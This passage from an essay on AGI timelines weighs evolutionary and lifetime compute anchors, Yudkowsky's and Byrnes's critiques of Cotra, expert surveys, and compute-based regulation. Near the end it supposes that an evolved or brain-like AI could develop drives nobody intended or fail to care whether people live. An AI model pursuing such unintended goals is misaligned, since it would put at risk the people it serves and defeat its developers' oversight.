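Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence may be poor evidence that the search is easy. Suppose human-like intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with simple animals if it is easy to evolve, and on one in 10^15 if it is hard. An astronomer who picked such a planet at random and found intelligent life there would have overwhelming evidence that it was easy. But we didn't pick Earth at random. In a large enough universe, some planets produce intelligence even if it is hard to evolve, and anyone who asks how hard it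 is must live on a planet that did.

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour theories on which more observers like you exist, so you should still think that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Your existence may then be almost no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

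The same uncertainty affects the 10^41 FLOP figure, which is the compute used in one successful attempt. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a billion, an engineer who copied it without improvements would need about 10^50 FLOP.

Other animals give better evidence. Octopuses solve puzzles and remember the solutions, yet their last common ancestor with us lived over 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. People could have evolved without clever octopuses, so the selection effect can't account for octopus intelligence. Crows and parrots are also intelligent, but they are weaker evidence because the ancestor they share with us was already a vertebrate with a fairly complex brain. Evolution therefore seems to reach moderate intelligence without extraordinary luck. No other lineage has reached human intelligence, so we can infer less about how much luck the step from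 moderate to human intelligence took.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected Cotra's whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching them on one quantity tells us very little. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have forecast human-level AI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. Moravec made a similar mistake in 1988, when he predicted that machines would match people once computers reached the brain's processing power, around 2010.

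Yudkowsky also expected somebody to find a new approach before the old one became affordable on Cotra's schedule. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift has happened so far. Models that reason at length before answering were a noticeable change, but the older trends mostly continued. Yudkowsky was still right that 2050 was too late, although existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected rather than being replaced.

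The speed of that improvement supports part of his criticism. If algorithms get three times more efficient every year, the computation needed for a given result falls a thousandfold in a little over six years, a change as large as Cotra's whole adjustment to the lifetime anchor. A biological comparison can't determine the requirement while researchers are changing it that quickly, but it may still help rule out extreme estimates.

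### One gaming card or a thousand

In 2025 Byrnes guessed that AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, both to run and to train from scratch. The training claim is surprising because Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* estimates that training GPT-3 on the kind of machine that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years.

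A good gaming card does roughly 10^14 FLOP a second, so it would need over 300 years to perform the 10^24 FLOP of the unadjusted lifetime anchor. One card could get through 32 years of experience in a year only if the brain's useful computation were not much more than 3 × 10^12 FLOP a second, about 300 times less than Cotra assumed. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take 12.5 terabytes of memory, about 400 times what a top gaming card holds. Byrnes must therefore think that most of what neurons and synapses do is irrelevant to intelligence or has a software equivalent that needs far less computation and memory.

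Byrnes defends part of this in *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, where he disputes Cotra's factor of a thousand. He argues that her 10^15 FLOP a second already translates neurons into computer operations, so a further penalty for human engineering counts the inefficiency twice. On chips that do 5 billion FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP a second takes 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another thousand would give 200 megawatts, which he thinks makes no sense. This is a good reply to Cotra's comparison with other human-made things, but it answers her point about data only if the new algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain. Byrnes assumes this in the essay and doesn't try to prove it.

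Knoche, writing in 2026, thinks training would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best gaming card can provide. A thousand cards working for a year would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training computation. But this is his minimum, and he expects most ways of closing the gap with human learning to need more computation than leading models use now. He thinks learning from less data mostly means using more computation on each example, through larger networks, replay and planning. He is less sure how much computation would be needed to run a finished model, which can be much smaller than the system that trained it.

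Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which could make human-level AI harder to build. In 2021 Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. If each neuron did a thousand times more useful computation than Cotra assumed, the total over a human lifetime would be 10^27 FLOP, and Byrnes's guess would be badly wrong. However, a neuron can be hard to imitate even if some of its complexity isn't useful, just as a full physical model of a transistor is much more complicated than the switch it implements.

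Even an algorithm that needs little compute would take time to put to use. Byrnes guessed in 2021 that it would take three to six years to get from a first crude version to fast, reliable software that can train large models. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, but a successor could use chips, money and skilled people that already exist. AI can also do more of the programming now than when Byrnes made his guess, so the delay might be shorter.

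The timing also depends on whether copies of a brain-like learner could study different things and then pool what they had learned. If they couldn't, training would have to go step by step through something like a childhood, though perhaps at high speed. Studying animals can't settle this, because animals can't copy and merge themselves. Byrnes thinks some learning must be sequential even if copies can pool it, since a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra.

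### What researchers expect

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 researchers for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They asked which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, followed by algorithms from computational neuroscience and integrated cognitive architectures, both with 42 per cent. Artificial neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 per cent and large datasets 36 per cent.

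Overall, 29 per cent of respondents chose whole-brain emulation, including 46 per cent of those from conferences on artificial general intelligence but none of those from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The survey is now mainly useful as history, because recent progress came from combining neural networks, hardware and data, each of which got fewer votes than cognitive science.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is strong evidence that many researchers think new ideas are needed, but it doesn't show that they expect those ideas to come from the brain. Somebody who favours adding symbolic reasoning programs would have given the same answer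 as somebody who wants to copy the cortex. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes quickly, as the arrival of reasoning models showed.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, assumes that AI can help produce new ideas. Its December 2025 model starts from the growing length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, then estimates how much research would speed up as AI got better at programming and at choosing promising experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that serious self-improvement would begin when AI could handle projects lasting between a few weeks and a few months. On this view, current methods don't have to reach human-level learning themselves, as long as they can produce an AI good enough at research to find what is missing. The need for a new principle would then be a much weaker reason to expect a long wait.

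The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, mostly asks what AI will achieve and leaves the method open. In findings it published in November 2025, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge, in 2030, that the world best matched a "rapid progress" scenario. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. People who expect scaling to work could give the same answer as people who expect a breakthrough, so the figure doesn't show which route the experts expect.

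Many forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, whichever route the forecaster expects. Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, estimates that superintelligent brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away, roughly 2031 to 2051, though he allows that it could come sooner or later. His range overlaps heavily with Sutskever's, and both are fairly close to what the corrected version of Cotra's model implies.

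### Who could build it, and what they would have to decide

If current methods are enough, human-level AI will probably come from the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs. If a principle is missing, the field would be open to more people. Sutskever points out that AlexNet took two graphics chips, and that none of the experiments in the original transformer paper used more than 64, equivalent, he thinks, to about two of today's. He still expects more computation to help anyone who wants to build the best system, and if one company succeeded, its rivals would learn that something different was possible, though not how to do it. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, Byrnes gives a chance of over 25 per cent that training would cost less than $10 million once people understood the algorithm, an amount thousands of organisations could afford.

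An advance from brain maps might spread even more widely, because projects such as FlyWire and MICrONS publish their data. By contrast, no company or government could attempt to reproduce evolution's search with present technology if it required anything like 10^41 FLOP.

The route also affects whether governments could control AI by controlling computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A year on Byrnes's single gaming card would use about 1/3,000 of that, and no inspector could find every such card. Knoche concludes that limits on computation will probably stay relevant, because he doubts that there is an algorithm that needs much less computation. But his minimum of a thousand cards for a year falls below the European threshold, so his conclusion depends on the true requirement being well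 above it.

Such limits may also fail to cover learning that happens after release. Sutskever imagines a system like a bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Much of its ability would come from computation after the original training run, so tests before release would reveal less about what it could eventually do.

Designers of a brain-like learner would also have to write its reward function. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that nobody knows what reward function would make such a system care whether people live or die. Designers can't leave the function empty, either. His example is MuZero, a program that learns games by planning, which would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

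Developers also use rewards to train language models, but these models first pick up a good deal of human behaviour from a huge amount of human writing. Byrnes thinks this makes them easier to steer towards common-sense obedience, and that the same approach won't work for a brain-like learner.

Rewards may matter for competence as well as for safety. Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution built emotions into how people judge their progress before they know the outcome. He thinks a machine could learn without such judgements, but more slowly.

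Designers would face different decisions on other routes. If they evolved an AI, they would choose the test for survival, but the survivors might develop drives that nobody intended, much as people were selected for reproducing but enjoy sex while using contraception. A brain emulation would have the motives of the person it copied, so its makers would have to choose whom to copy.
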